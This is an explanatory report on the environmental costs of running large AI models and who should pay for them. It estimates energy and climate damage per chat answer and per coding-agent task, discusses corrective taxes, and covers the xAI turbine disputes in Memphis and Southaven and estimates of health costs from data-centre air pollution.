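# Who should pay for the environmental costs of running large AI models

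## What costs does running an AI model impose on other people?

Large AI models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code. They run on specialised chips in data centres, and every answer they produce uses electricity and cooling and slightly wears the hardware. Engineers call running a finished model inference, and they call the earlier work of building it from very large amounts of text and other data training. A single training run takes an enormous amount of computation. Inference takes far less each time, but it happens billions of times a day. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that researchers increasingly regard inference as the main environmental burden of operating AI.

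By mid-2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, roughly New York State's peak demand, according to Ostrovsky's guide for the research group Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*. All data centres together produce less than 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and AI accounts for only part of that, but data centres' power needs have been doubling roughly every year. The companies and customers involved pay most of the costs, including chips, buildings and electricity, but some of the damage falls on people who neither sold nor bought the service. The argument over who should answer for that damage depends a good deal on who makes which decisions.

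### One request, from screen to power plant

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chat assistant about a late parcel. The assistant uses a model that someone else built. The shop is a deployer, a business or public body that uses a model in its own product or service. It decided to use a model for this job, chose which one, wrote the standing instructions sent with every customer's question, and pays for each answer. The customer decides whether to ask and what to ask, and usually pays nothing extra.

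The question goes next to the developer, the company that trained the model and sells access to it. Developers commonly charge deployers by the token, a fragment of text that OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts at about three-quarters of an English word. The shop pays for the tokens that go in, including its own instructions, and the tokens that come out. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, rough working that the customer never sees as part of the answer, so a two-line reply can take far more computation than its length suggests. OpenAI bills these tokens as output too. The developer decides how large the model is, how much reasoning it does by default and what a token costs. It also pays for the computing power, which it owns or rents.

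AI models run in data centres. A data centre's operator is the company that owns or runs the building and, often, the servers inside it. It chooses the site, the cooling system and the source of electricity, and it pays for power, water and upkeep. How much else it controls varies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which requires operators of all but the smaller data centres to report their energy and water use, describes three arrangements. An enterprise data centre serves a single company, which manages everything in it. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator supplies the building and the servers, and customers run their own software on those servers. In a colocation data centre, the operator sells space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, so the customers choose how efficient the chips are and the operator chooses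 how to cool them.

Data centres usually get their electricity through a utility, which plans the lines and substations, proposes rates to a regulator, and pays for the network and for the power it generates or buys. The owner of a power plant chooses its fuel when building it and pays for that fuel whenever the plant runs. In some countries, the owner also pays a charge on the plant's carbon dioxide emissions. Ostrovsky explains that AI companies that could not get a grid connection fast enough have turned to generating their own power on site, typically from natural gas.

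The power plant charges the utility, the utility charges the data-centre operator, and so on back along the same path to the shop, which has to recover the expense through the prices of its goods. Any billed cost can therefore reach the people who wanted the answer. Nobody sends a bill for some harms, such as the effect of the plant's exhaust on its neighbours, so the people harmed bear them.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another when it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. The power plant is upstream of the developer, which is upstream of the shop. An upstream charge falls early in the chain, on fuel, electricity or the data centre, while a downstream charge falls late, on tokens or subscriptions. Cen and colleagues prefer the term "network" because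 chip makers, data suppliers and investors also contribute from outside this single line.

No single party controls all the environmental costs of running an AI model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI risks in general, adding that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that arise further up the supply chain. Knowledge of environmental costs is divided in the same way. A shop that uses a model knows what an answer is worth to it, while the data-centre operator measures the energy used.

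### One company in several roles

One company often fills several of these roles. Google trains models, runs data centres and offers its own chatbot, so it can answer a question typed into its Gemini app without involving another firm. xAI, which develops the Grok models, also took on the power plant's role in Memphis, Tennessee, where it powered its data centre with its own gas turbines. A person who uses a developer's chatbot directly, on a free or paid plan, is an individual customer, with no separate deployer in between.

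The word "operator" has different meanings in this field. In the European reporting rule, it means the company that runs a data centre. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, operators are the companies and individuals that access the models through a programming interface, typically to build products. This report calls them deployers. The EU's AI Act uses "operator" as a broader legal term, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page to include providers (roughly, developers), deployers, importers, distributors and others. From here on, "operator" means a data-centre operator, and a business that builds on a model is called a deployer.

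### When a price leaves out a cost

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on others and that the price of the activity leaves out. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer published by the International Monetary Fund, explains the idea by comparing two totals. The private cost of a product is what its producer pays. The social cost is the private cost plus the harm to everybody else. Where the social cost is the higher of the two, companies produce more than they would if they had to pay for the harm as well. (Externalities can also be benefits, as when one firm's research helps others, and there the market produces too little.)

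Suppose a batch of AI work costs a company $10 to supply and sells for $10. Generating the electricity for it does a further $1 of harm to people who live near the power plant, so the social cost is $11. A customer who values the work at $15 gains $5 by buying it, which is more than the neighbours lose. A customer who values it at $10.50 will also buy it, gaining 50 cents while the neighbours lose $1. Both the company and the customer are content with that second sale, but it leaves people as a whole 50 cents worse off.

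Internalising the cost means making whoever causes it take it into account, usually by paying for it. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou suggested doing this with a tax equal to the harm. Economists now call this a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax and define it as equal to the external cost of one more unit of the activity. In the example, a $1 tax raises the price to $11 if the company passes all of it on. The customer who valued the work at $10.50 then stops buying it, while the one who valued it at $15 continues.

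The tax can also change how the company does the work, if the amount owed depends on the harm. Suppose cleaner electricity would add 50 cents to the cost of the batch and cut the harm from a dollar to 20 cents. A company taxed on the harm would switch, because it would then pay 70 cents instead of a dollar. If the tax were a flat dollar per batch, switching would cost the company 50 cents and save it nothing.

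A corrective tax does not by itself compensate anyone. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that the revenue need not go to the people harmed unless the law earmarks it for them. The paper also distinguishes between who legally owes the tax and its incidence, meaning who ends up poorer after prices adjust.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes internalise a cost without a tax, by bargaining with each other. In Helbling's illustration, a landlord pays a polluter to pollute less and recovers the money through higher rents. Such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiating costs and no hidden information. One landlord and one factory might meet those conditions, but a deal over the atmosphere is hard to reach because everybody shares it and nobody owns it.

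### The kinds of cost, and which already have a price

Existing charges cover some of the harm from running AI models. If the power plant in the example were already paying 60 cents in pollution charges, the price would leave out only 40 cents of the harm, and a new tax of $1 would charge for the other 60 cents twice. Faivre and Cen acknowledge this risk of double counting and conclude that a tax should target environmental costs that existing taxes miss.

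Climate damage comes mainly from burning gas and coal for electricity, and it is spread across the world and into the future. Some of these emissions already carry a carbon price. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) puts the share of greenhouse gas emissions under a direct carbon price at just over 29 per cent, and the average price at nearly $21 a tonne. Coverage is higher for electricity than for most sectors, at over half of emissions, according to the 2025 key messages on the page for the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026). Some power bills therefore already include a carbon charge, which is passed on to the developer and the shop. Whether the charge is high enough depends on the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

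Gas turbines and other fuel-burning plants also emit air pollutants such as nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease. Most of this harm occurs much closer to the source. Governments control this pollution mainly through permits and equipment standards. The price of electricity includes the cost of the equipment but mostly leaves out the harm from pollution that still escapes.

Data centres use water to cool their chips, and many power plants need it too. This may have little effect on other people in a wet region, but in a dry one it can leave less water for everybody else. Operators pay for their water, but Faivre and Cen note that utilities keep it cheap so that all residents can afford it, on the principle that the price should cover only the building and running of the supply system. A price set this way does not reflect how scarce the water is.

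Making and disposing of the hardware causes damage at mines, chip factories and scrapyards. Schön and colleagues describe acid drainage from copper mines and chip-making processes that rely on about 500 chemicals, many of them with a strong warming effect. Only 22.3 per cent of the world's electronic waste was formally collected and recycled in 2022. The price of a chip includes the factory's energy bills, including any carbon price it pays, but mostly leaves out the cost of the spoiled land and the waste. The same servers may train models as well as run them, so only part of this damage comes from running them.

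Unlike these other costs, grid costs harm people by raising their electricity bills. A utility that expects new data centres may invest in capacity for them in advance. Faivre and Cen explain that if the data centres then use less power than forecast, the utility may, with its regulator's approval, recover the money from other customers, including households whose own use has not changed. But Ostrovsky notes that where the grid has spare capacity, the extra sales can allow a utility to reduce its rates. Data centres pay part of the grid's cost through their own rates, and how much other people pay depends on how the regulator divides the bill.

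It is debatable whether every rise in electricity bills counts as an externality. When higher demand raises the market price of power, many economists would say that prices are working as they should, because everyone who uses the scarce power, including the data centre, pays more for it. Faivre and Cen nonetheless treat rising local prices as a likely externality of AI, partly because the demand comes from many distant places while nearby residents pay the higher prices. The case for calling it an externality is stronger when a utility builds a power line for one customer and charges the others for it.

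## How large is the unpaid cost of one answer or one agent task?

Climate damage is the easiest of these costs to express in money, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it enters the air. The climate cost of any use of AI is the electricity used, multiplied by the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity and the cost of the harm done by each tonne. People dispute all three numbers. Harm to health and water supplies is additional, and it varies too much from place to place for one general figure.

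### The electricity behind a chat answer

Energy use on this scale is measured in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills.

Google has published the fullest measurement so far. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, based on metering the machines that run the app. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, spare machines kept ready for a surge in traffic 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion about 0.02 Wh. The paper also gives a figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the working AI chips in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy use per prompt. The 0.24 Wh figure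 is better for estimating what a prompt costs other people, because Google would not run the spare machines or the cooling if nobody used the app.

Even the higher figure describes a typical prompt and leaves out those that use the most energy. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt, finds the model that handles the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a small share of prompts, some of them very long, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up the mean. The median is reasonable for describing an ordinary prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts underestimates the total energy used.

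Google's figure also leaves out training. Ostrovsky estimates about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The two estimates cover different models and prompts, so the gap between them does not measure training's share. One more message causes no more training, so a charge meant to reflect the harm from that message should leave training out. Training should count when a company decides whether to develop another model, because the company expects revenue from future messages to pay for its development.

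Older estimates differ far more widely. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published energy estimates, lists figures for a short chat answer from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The lowest is for a small, freely available model, and the highest is from a 2023 calculation based on early analysts' assumptions. Bahi scaled the estimates to a common boundary. For example, he multiplied chip-only figures by 1.72, the ratio of Google's total energy use to the energy its chips use. After scaling, five estimates for the standard models of large chat services, or for a typical large-scale service, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The database's reference value is 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. This value excludes spare machines and hardware manufacturing, so it slightly understates the total.

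Energy estimates are less certain for answers that involve long hidden reasoning. Bahi gives 4.7 Wh per answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh, but nine of the ten estimates behind that value come from a single modelling study. Generating a short video clip uses about 124 Wh, with a range of 4.3 to 944 Wh.

### Why a coding agent uses hundreds of times more

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results. One instruction can trigger a dozen or more calls to the model, each of which resends the whole history of the session. The provider keeps a cache of intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. Reading from the cache takes much less energy than reprocessing the text, but it still takes some, because the model reads the stored results for every new token it writes. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia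 and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, calculate that a single agent call takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary request, if there is no cache, and 4.8 times if there is one.

Nobody outside the AI companies can measure the energy used by one answer or agent task, so the best-known estimates start from users' own logs. Anthropic's Claude Code keeps a log on the user's computer of every token it reads and writes, but not of the energy used. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, converted tokens to energy using an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used 40 Wh to read about 100,000 tokens and write about 530. He assumed that energy use is proportional to price. Anthropic charged five times as much for a written token as for a read one, so he counted each written token as five read tokens. Dividing the 40 Wh by the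 resulting total of about 102,650 gives roughly 390 Wh per million tokens read, and five times that, 1,950 Wh, per million written. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal reading rate for cached tokens, so he assigned them 39 Wh per million.

Using those factors, Couch estimated that his median session used 41 Wh and his median working day, when he often ran two or three agents at once, used 1,300 Wh. He calls the method napkin maths. Prices reflect business strategy as well as energy, and he had to assume that Anthropic's largest model used about as much energy per token as GPT-4o. His factors would have been half as large if he had started from Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token request.

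The figure that most people now quote comes from a larger log. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens, of which 96 per cent were cache reads and 0.4 per cent were text that the model wrote. His central estimate is 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. Much of the range comes from one unknown, the energy used to read a cached token, which he varied from 1 to 25 per cent of the energy for a fresh one. He also tried three published conversion methods, but one was Couch's and another also inferred energy from prices, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

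Bahi's reference value of 150 Wh for one coding-agent task comes from Hausfather alone. Couch's estimate is lower, at 41 Wh for a whole session, because he used far fewer tokens. Hausfather's average prompt consumed 2.9 million tokens, and Couch's median session about 592,000. Per million tokens, the estimates are about 53 Wh for Hausfather and 69 Wh for Couch, so the two men converted tokens to energy in much the same way.

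The conversion from tokens to energy could be far off. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, ran two estimators over one engineer's Claude Code logs, which covered 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens. EcoLogits, an existing tool that derives chip energy only from the tokens a model writes, gave about 10 kWh, or 13 Wh per task. Their own estimator, which adds the work of reading the cache, gave about 250 kWh, or 330 Wh per task. Couch's factors, applied to the same token counts, would give about 67 kWh, or 90 Wh per task.

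The lowest of these figures is the hardest to defend. When Vartziotis and colleagues timed three freely available models, each new token took steadily longer to generate as the stored text grew, so an estimate that ignores the stored text must be incomplete. But they place their own figure at or towards the high end of the plausible range. They had checked their method only on requests of about 500 input and 500 output tokens, and the sessions in the log were hundreds of times longer. Other starting estimates widen the spread further. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses a published estimate of 33.8 Wh for a demanding GPT-5 request, whereas Couch's factors would give about 7 Wh.

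Researchers have measured agents' energy use directly, but only on small systems. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 50 software tasks on a server with two AI chips and metered about 830 Wh per task, excluding energy for cooling the building. That is more than five times Hausfather's figure, even though the model was of modest size. The main reason is that the whole server worked for one agent and kept drawing power while the agent ran its tests. When the researchers instead had the server handle many ordinary chat requests at once, as commercial providers do, it used one sixty-third as much energy per generated token as it had with the agent.

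A heavy user's agent task probably uses energy on the order of 150 Wh, and the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

### From electricity to climate damage

For the second number, the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour, 0.4 kg is a round figure slightly above the US average. Hausfather uses 0.341 kg, and Vartziotis and colleagues use 0.384 kg, which covers the full life cycle of the power supply. National grids range from 0.035 kg in Sweden to 0.589 kg in Poland.

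Companies can also count the emissions from the same electricity in two ways. Location-based emissions reflect the mix of power on the local grid, while market-based emissions credit a company for the clean power it has contracted to buy. For 2024, Elsworth and colleagues report 0.345 kg per kWh for Google using the location-based method and 0.094 kg using the market-based method, and their published emissions for a Gemini prompt use the market-based figure. Using that figure cuts the estimated damage by almost three-quarters. This is justified only to the extent that Google's contracts led to clean power that would not otherwise have existed, so the central calculation here uses a location-based figure.

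The third number is the social cost of carbon. The usual value, $190 a tonne, comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The agency projected population, income and emissions, used a climate model to estimate the warming from one extra tonne, estimated the resulting losses around the world, and converted future losses into present money. This conversion depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year of delay. At a constant 2 per cent, $100 of harm a century from now counts as about $14 today, and at 1.5 per cent, about $23.

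The $190 figure is for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars, with a discount rate that starts at 2 per cent. A starting rate of 2.5 per cent gives $120, and 1.5 per cent gives $340. The value is higher for later emissions. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $210 for a tonne emitted in 2025, and adjusting for inflation since 2020 would raise that further. EPA thought its estimates were probably too low because they omit, among other things, most damage from extreme weather and changing rainfall.

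The US government no longer endorses any estimate of the social cost of carbon. In May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told federal agencies that there was no longer a uniform estimate, and that those still required to count emissions should not put a money value on them because the uncertainties were too great. A month later, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the agency had proposed repealing its power-plant rules without pricing the climate damage. Some state officials still use the idea. *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reported in October that a state governor's new energy plan refers to it. The uncertainty is some reason to doubt any single figure, but it is a poor reason to leave the damage out, which treats it as zero. A US appeals court rejected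 that approach in 2008 when a transport agency tried it.

At $190 a tonne, a kilogram of carbon dioxide does 19 cents of harm, so a kilowatt-hour that emits 0.4 kg does 7.6 cents of harm. A short answer uses 0.00034 kWh and does about 0.003 cents of harm, so it takes nearly 400 of them to do one cent of harm. A reasoning answer does about 0.04 cents of harm, and an agent task does 1.1 cents.

| Electricity (kg of CO2 per kWh) | Harm per tonne | Harm per kWh | Short answer, 0.34 Wh | Agent task, 150 Wh |
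|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (0.035) | $190 | 0.7 cents | 0.0002 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Near US average (0.4) | $120 | 4.8 cents | 0.0016 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Near US average (0.4) | $190 | 7.6 cents | 0.0026 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Near US average (0.4) | $340 | 13.6 cents | 0.0046 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Poland (0.589) | $190 | 11.2 cents | 0.0038 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Poland (0.589) | $340 | 20.0 cents | 0.0068 cents | 3.0 cents |

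In some places, part of this cost is already paid. A power plant that pays the world average carbon price of about $21 a tonne includes roughly 0.8 of the 7.6 cents in the price of its electricity, which leaves 6.8 cents unpaid.

### The damage beside the price

Couch's median day uses 1,300 Wh, which causes about 10 cents of climate damage. He estimated that he spends $15 to $20 on tokens on a typical day, so the damage is between 0.5 and 0.7 per cent of the price.

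This comparison is partly circular. Because Couch assumed that energy follows price, every dollar spent at the rates he used for Anthropic's largest model corresponds to about 78 Wh, whatever mix of tokens it buys. The result therefore compares Epoch AI's energy estimate for one GPT-4o request with Anthropic's price list. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a later software project whose AI agents read 4.73 billion tokens, at a cost of about $1,740. On Couch's factors, its tokens come to roughly 260 kWh and about $20 of damage, or 1.1 per cent of the price. This percentage is higher than Couch's mainly because the project paid a twentieth of the normal rate for cached tokens, while Couch paid a tenth, and the assumed energy per cached token was the same.

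A check that does not rely on token prices supports the same conclusion. Josh You of Epoch AI, replying to Couch, estimated that Anthropic was using more than 80 megawatts to run its models when its revenue was about $10 billion a year. Eighty megawatts for a year is 0.7 billion kWh. At 7.6 cents of damage per kWh, that comes to about $53 million, or half a per cent of revenue. Because 80 megawatts was a minimum, the true share could be higher.

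The unpaid cost stays small under harsher assumptions. For the same log, the estimator built by Vartziotis and colleagues puts energy use at nearly four times the figure from Couch's factors, which would raise the damage on his typical day to about 2 per cent of his spending. Assuming Polish electricity and a carbon cost of $340 a tonne would raise it to 5 or 6 per cent.

Customers who pay $15 for a day's work value it at $15 or more, so the gains from paid use of this kind are many times its climate damage. This comparison doesn't apply to free services, where the customer may value an answer at almost nothing, but the damage there is small in absolute terms. Someone who sends 20 messages a day to a free chatbot does about 33 cents of damage a year, at Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh per message. Hausfather's use of agents, continued for a year, would emit around 370 kg of carbon dioxide and do about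 $70 of damage.

The damage, at 7.6 cents per kWh, is 45 per cent of the 16.8 cents that Bahi uses as the average electricity price for American homes. Electricity is a small part of what an AI customer pays for, so a charge that hardly changes the price of an answer could still change which power a data centre buys.

### From one answer to a billion users

TokWatt relates personal use to the output of power stations. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, they use 24 billion Wh every 24 hours, an average draw of one gigawatt (a billion watts), which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over a year, that is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each), and at 7.6 cents per kWh the damage is about $670 million.

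Chat alone would use relatively little power, but agent tasks would add much more. Five short answers a day for each of a billion people would draw 0.07 gigawatts and do under $50 million of damage a year. Bahi's example of a mixed day has 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, a long document, two images and one agent task. It uses 176 Wh, 85 per cent of it for the agent task. If a billion people used AI this way every day, they would draw 7.3 gigawatts and do nearly $5 billion of damage a year. With 20 short answers and ten agent tasks each, they would draw 63 gigawatts, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026.

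Few people use agents that heavily today, but AI's demand for electricity is already large. The research firm Gartner, whose forecast Bahi cites, expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, up from 447 TWh in 2025, with AI servers using 31 per cent. AI's share is about 175 TWh, an average of 20 gigawatts, which fits Ostrovsky's estimate of tens of gigawatts. At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, generating that electricity would emit 70 million tonnes a year and cause about $13 billion of damage. This total includes training, so the use of models accounts for only part of it.

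In *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, Kolasi and Damiani (2026) attribute 1.2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2026 to AI, which they describe as more than five times what others have reported. Their estimate is an outlier, since the usual figure for all data centres, including their non-AI work, is below 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions.

Harm of 0.003 cents per answer adds up to millions of dollars over enough answers, but that explains very little of the $13 billion total. At 0.34 Wh each, the billion messages a day that ChatGPT handled in late 2024 would need only about 14 megawatts, less than a thousandth of what AI servers now draw. Most of the electricity must therefore go to other things, such as training, agents, long reasoning and video, and the median chat prompt is a poor guide to any of them.

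Efficiency gains have not held down total energy use so far. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models. Over roughly the same period, people began handing whole tasks to agents, and Gartner expects data centres to use more than 1,200 TWh by 2030. The source of the power may matter more than further savings per answer. Hausfather calculates that running his own workload on largely clean electricity would cut its emissions by about 90 per cent. But he estimates that natural gas makes up nearly three-quarters of the on-site generation planned for American data centres.

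## Where does the damage land?

Chatbot users do not choose which data centre processes their questions, and usually cannot find out. Text travels so quickly that a company can send a request wherever it has spare chips or cheap power, a practice engineers call geographical load balancing. Shaolei Ren, a computer scientist at the University of California, Riverside, told Syed in *AI Environmental Equity* that average users would barely notice if their traffic ran between Mexico and Hong Kong. Wherever the user is, the exhaust is released and the water is used at the data centre and the power plants that supply it.

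The money also goes to different places from the damage. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates the pollution damage from powering about 2,800 American data centres in 2025 and compares it with each state's output from data processing and hosting. Virginia's data centres caused nearly 18 per cent of the damage, but the state had under 3 per cent of the industry's output. California's caused 2 per cent of the damage, and the state had 37 per cent of the output. Output is only a rough guide to profit, and the figures cover all kinds of computing, including cryptocurrency mining, which caused a quarter of the damage.

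About four-fifths of the damage in Muller's total comes from greenhouse gases, whose harm is global. The rest comes from air pollution, which harms people downwind of the power plant. That harm depends on the fuel, the weather and how many people breathe the pollution. The effects of water use, which Muller did not price, are also local.

### The turbines in Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. The local utility could supply 50 megawatts, and xAI wanted three times that. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), a TIME investigation, reported that the company brought in 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts and ran them without air permits. xAI said the turbines were legal, temporary and barely polluting. The site is a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with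 a median income of $37,000 and a long history of industrial pollution.

At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide levels before and after June 2024. The average concentration in South Memphis rose by 3 per cent. Peak concentrations rose by 79 per cent immediately around the data centre and by 9 per cent in Boxtown. The researchers considered the peaks a better guide to health effects, because high concentrations are more dangerous. But they thought the increase probably reflected both xAI's turbines and heavier use of the nearby Allen power plant.

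A University of Memphis team found much less cause for alarm. In its computer model, described in AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, the turbines raised fine-particle pollution by about 1 per cent, from a level that already exceeded the national limit. Nitrogen dioxide stayed well below national standards. The model relied on xAI's own emissions figures, and its results hold only if those figures are accurate, as The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality* stressed. The team says that later measurements have confirmed its findings. The two universities disagree less than it seems, because average pollution can rise slightly while short peaks rise a lot. Neither team counted illnesses, so their work does not show how much the turbines have harmed people's health.

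Ostrovsky notes that xAI used the first Colossus to train its Grok 4 model, so at least part of that pollution came from training. The second site, Colossus 2, is more relevant to the use of models because it runs the Grok chatbot, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group helping to sue xAI. The computers are in Memphis, but the turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where mobile generators need no air permit if they run for less than a year. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported in June that xAI had gone from 18 turbines there to 57 in about a year. The turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas, according to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution*. Residents have filed a separate suit over noise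 that they say disrupts their sleep and lowers their home values.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over 27 of the turbines. It is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). The US Justice Department sided with xAI and tried to have the case dismissed on constitutional grounds. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, as Jones reported in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (2026). Eleven days later she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. Neither ruling decided whether xAI had broken the law.

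xAI has also sought a permit for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP, has publicised a study that puts the health damage from those turbines at tens of millions of dollars.

Memphis gets property taxes in return. Chow reports a forecast of at least $25 million a year from the first data centre, and the mayor has proposed spending a quarter of what xAI pays within five miles of its sites. People in Southaven, who live beside the turbines for the second data centre, have no claim on Memphis's taxes.

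### Dirty air, in cents per kilowatt-hour

Most data centres take their power from the grid, so most of their air pollution comes from power plants that may be hundreds of miles away. The best-known estimate of the harm is in a paper first circulated in 2024 as *The Unpaid Toll*. The current version, by Han, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), is in *Health-Informed Computing*.

Han and colleagues divided the United States into 14 grid regions and calculated the share of each region's electricity that went to data centres. They attributed the same share of the region's power-plant pollution to data centres, then added an estimate for the data centres' backup diesel generators. Finally, they entered these emissions into COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency model that estimates how pollution spreads, how many deaths, heart attacks and asthma symptoms it causes in each county, and how much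 these harms cost.

The estimate for 2023 was about 430 deaths and a health cost of $6.7 billion (range $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion). Data centres used 176 billion kWh that year, so the health cost comes to 3.8 cents per kWh. Han and colleagues expect the annual cost to reach between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion by 2028, depending on how fast data centres grow.

The average cost in 2023 was $47 per household, but households in the worst-affected county bore about seven times as much. Several of the hardest-hit counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help power data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Exhaust from Virginia's backup generators also crosses state lines. Han and colleagues estimate that Montgomery County, Maryland, bears the highest total cost from those generators, while Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, ranks eighth.

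Mytton sharply criticized the first version of the paper in *Overestimating data center public health costs*. Han and colleagues had assumed that backup generators emit 10 per cent of what their permits allow. Mytton took this to mean that they run for 10 per cent of the year, about 36 days. Operators typically test them for only 12 to 24 hours, so he concluded that the assumption was 30 times too high. But permits limit generators to running for far less than a full year. The revised paper cites a Virginia state report that put actual emissions in 2023 at about 7 per cent of the permitted amount, so 10 per cent is somewhat high but not absurd. Generators also account for only 0.3 of the 3.8 cents. Mytton's other main objection was to an unexplained forecast of electricity demand, which the revision replaces with a range from a government laboratory's report that he considers credible.

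The age of the data is a more serious weakness. COBRA's emissions figures are projections that account for regulations only up to May 2018, and Han and colleagues warn that later changes add substantial uncertainty. Muller used 2025 power-plant data, at least for the main pollutants, and a different health model that counts only deaths. He put the local air damage at $4.6 billion for 251 billion kWh, or 1.8 cents per kWh, which is less than half of Han and colleagues' estimate.

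Both studies divide up the pollution that power plants already emit, but a corrective tax should reflect the harm from one more kilowatt-hour. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) used estimates of that harm for 13 regions, ranging from 0.4 to 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Local air pollution therefore adds perhaps 1 to 4 cents to the 7.6 cents of climate damage from a typical American kilowatt-hour. For an agent task that uses 150 Wh, it adds 0.15 to 0.6 cents to the 1.1 cents of climate damage.

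Damage varies widely between places, which the averages don't show. In the table, the Muller columns show his damage total for each state divided by the electricity its data centres used. The last column comes from Han and colleagues' estimates for running the same 30-million-kWh job at different sites, and excludes backup generators.

| Place | Climate damage per kWh (Muller) | Local air damage per kWh (Muller) | Local air damage per kWh at one site (Han and colleagues) |
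|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 5.8 cents | 0.8 cents | 0.8 cents (Prineville) |
| Texas | 7.6 cents | 1.3 cents | 1.7 cents (Fort Worth) |
| Virginia | 7.4 cents | 1.9 cents | 5.4 cents (Henrico) |
| Ohio | 9.9 cents | 3.1 cents | 5.4 cents (New Albany) |
| Tennessee | 11.2 cents | 3.5 cents | 1.1 cents (Gallatin) |
| Iowa | 11.1 cents | 4.1 cents | 8.4 cents (Altoona) |
| United States | 8.0 cents | 1.8 cents | 3.5 cents (all data centres) |

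Local air damage varies about fivefold between these states in Muller's figures and more than tenfold between the sites in Han and colleagues' figures. Climate damage per kWh varies only about twofold. Both studies show low damage in Oregon and high damage in Iowa, but their estimates for Tennessee differ by a factor of three, with one above the national average and the other below it.

### Why a litre matters more in a dry place

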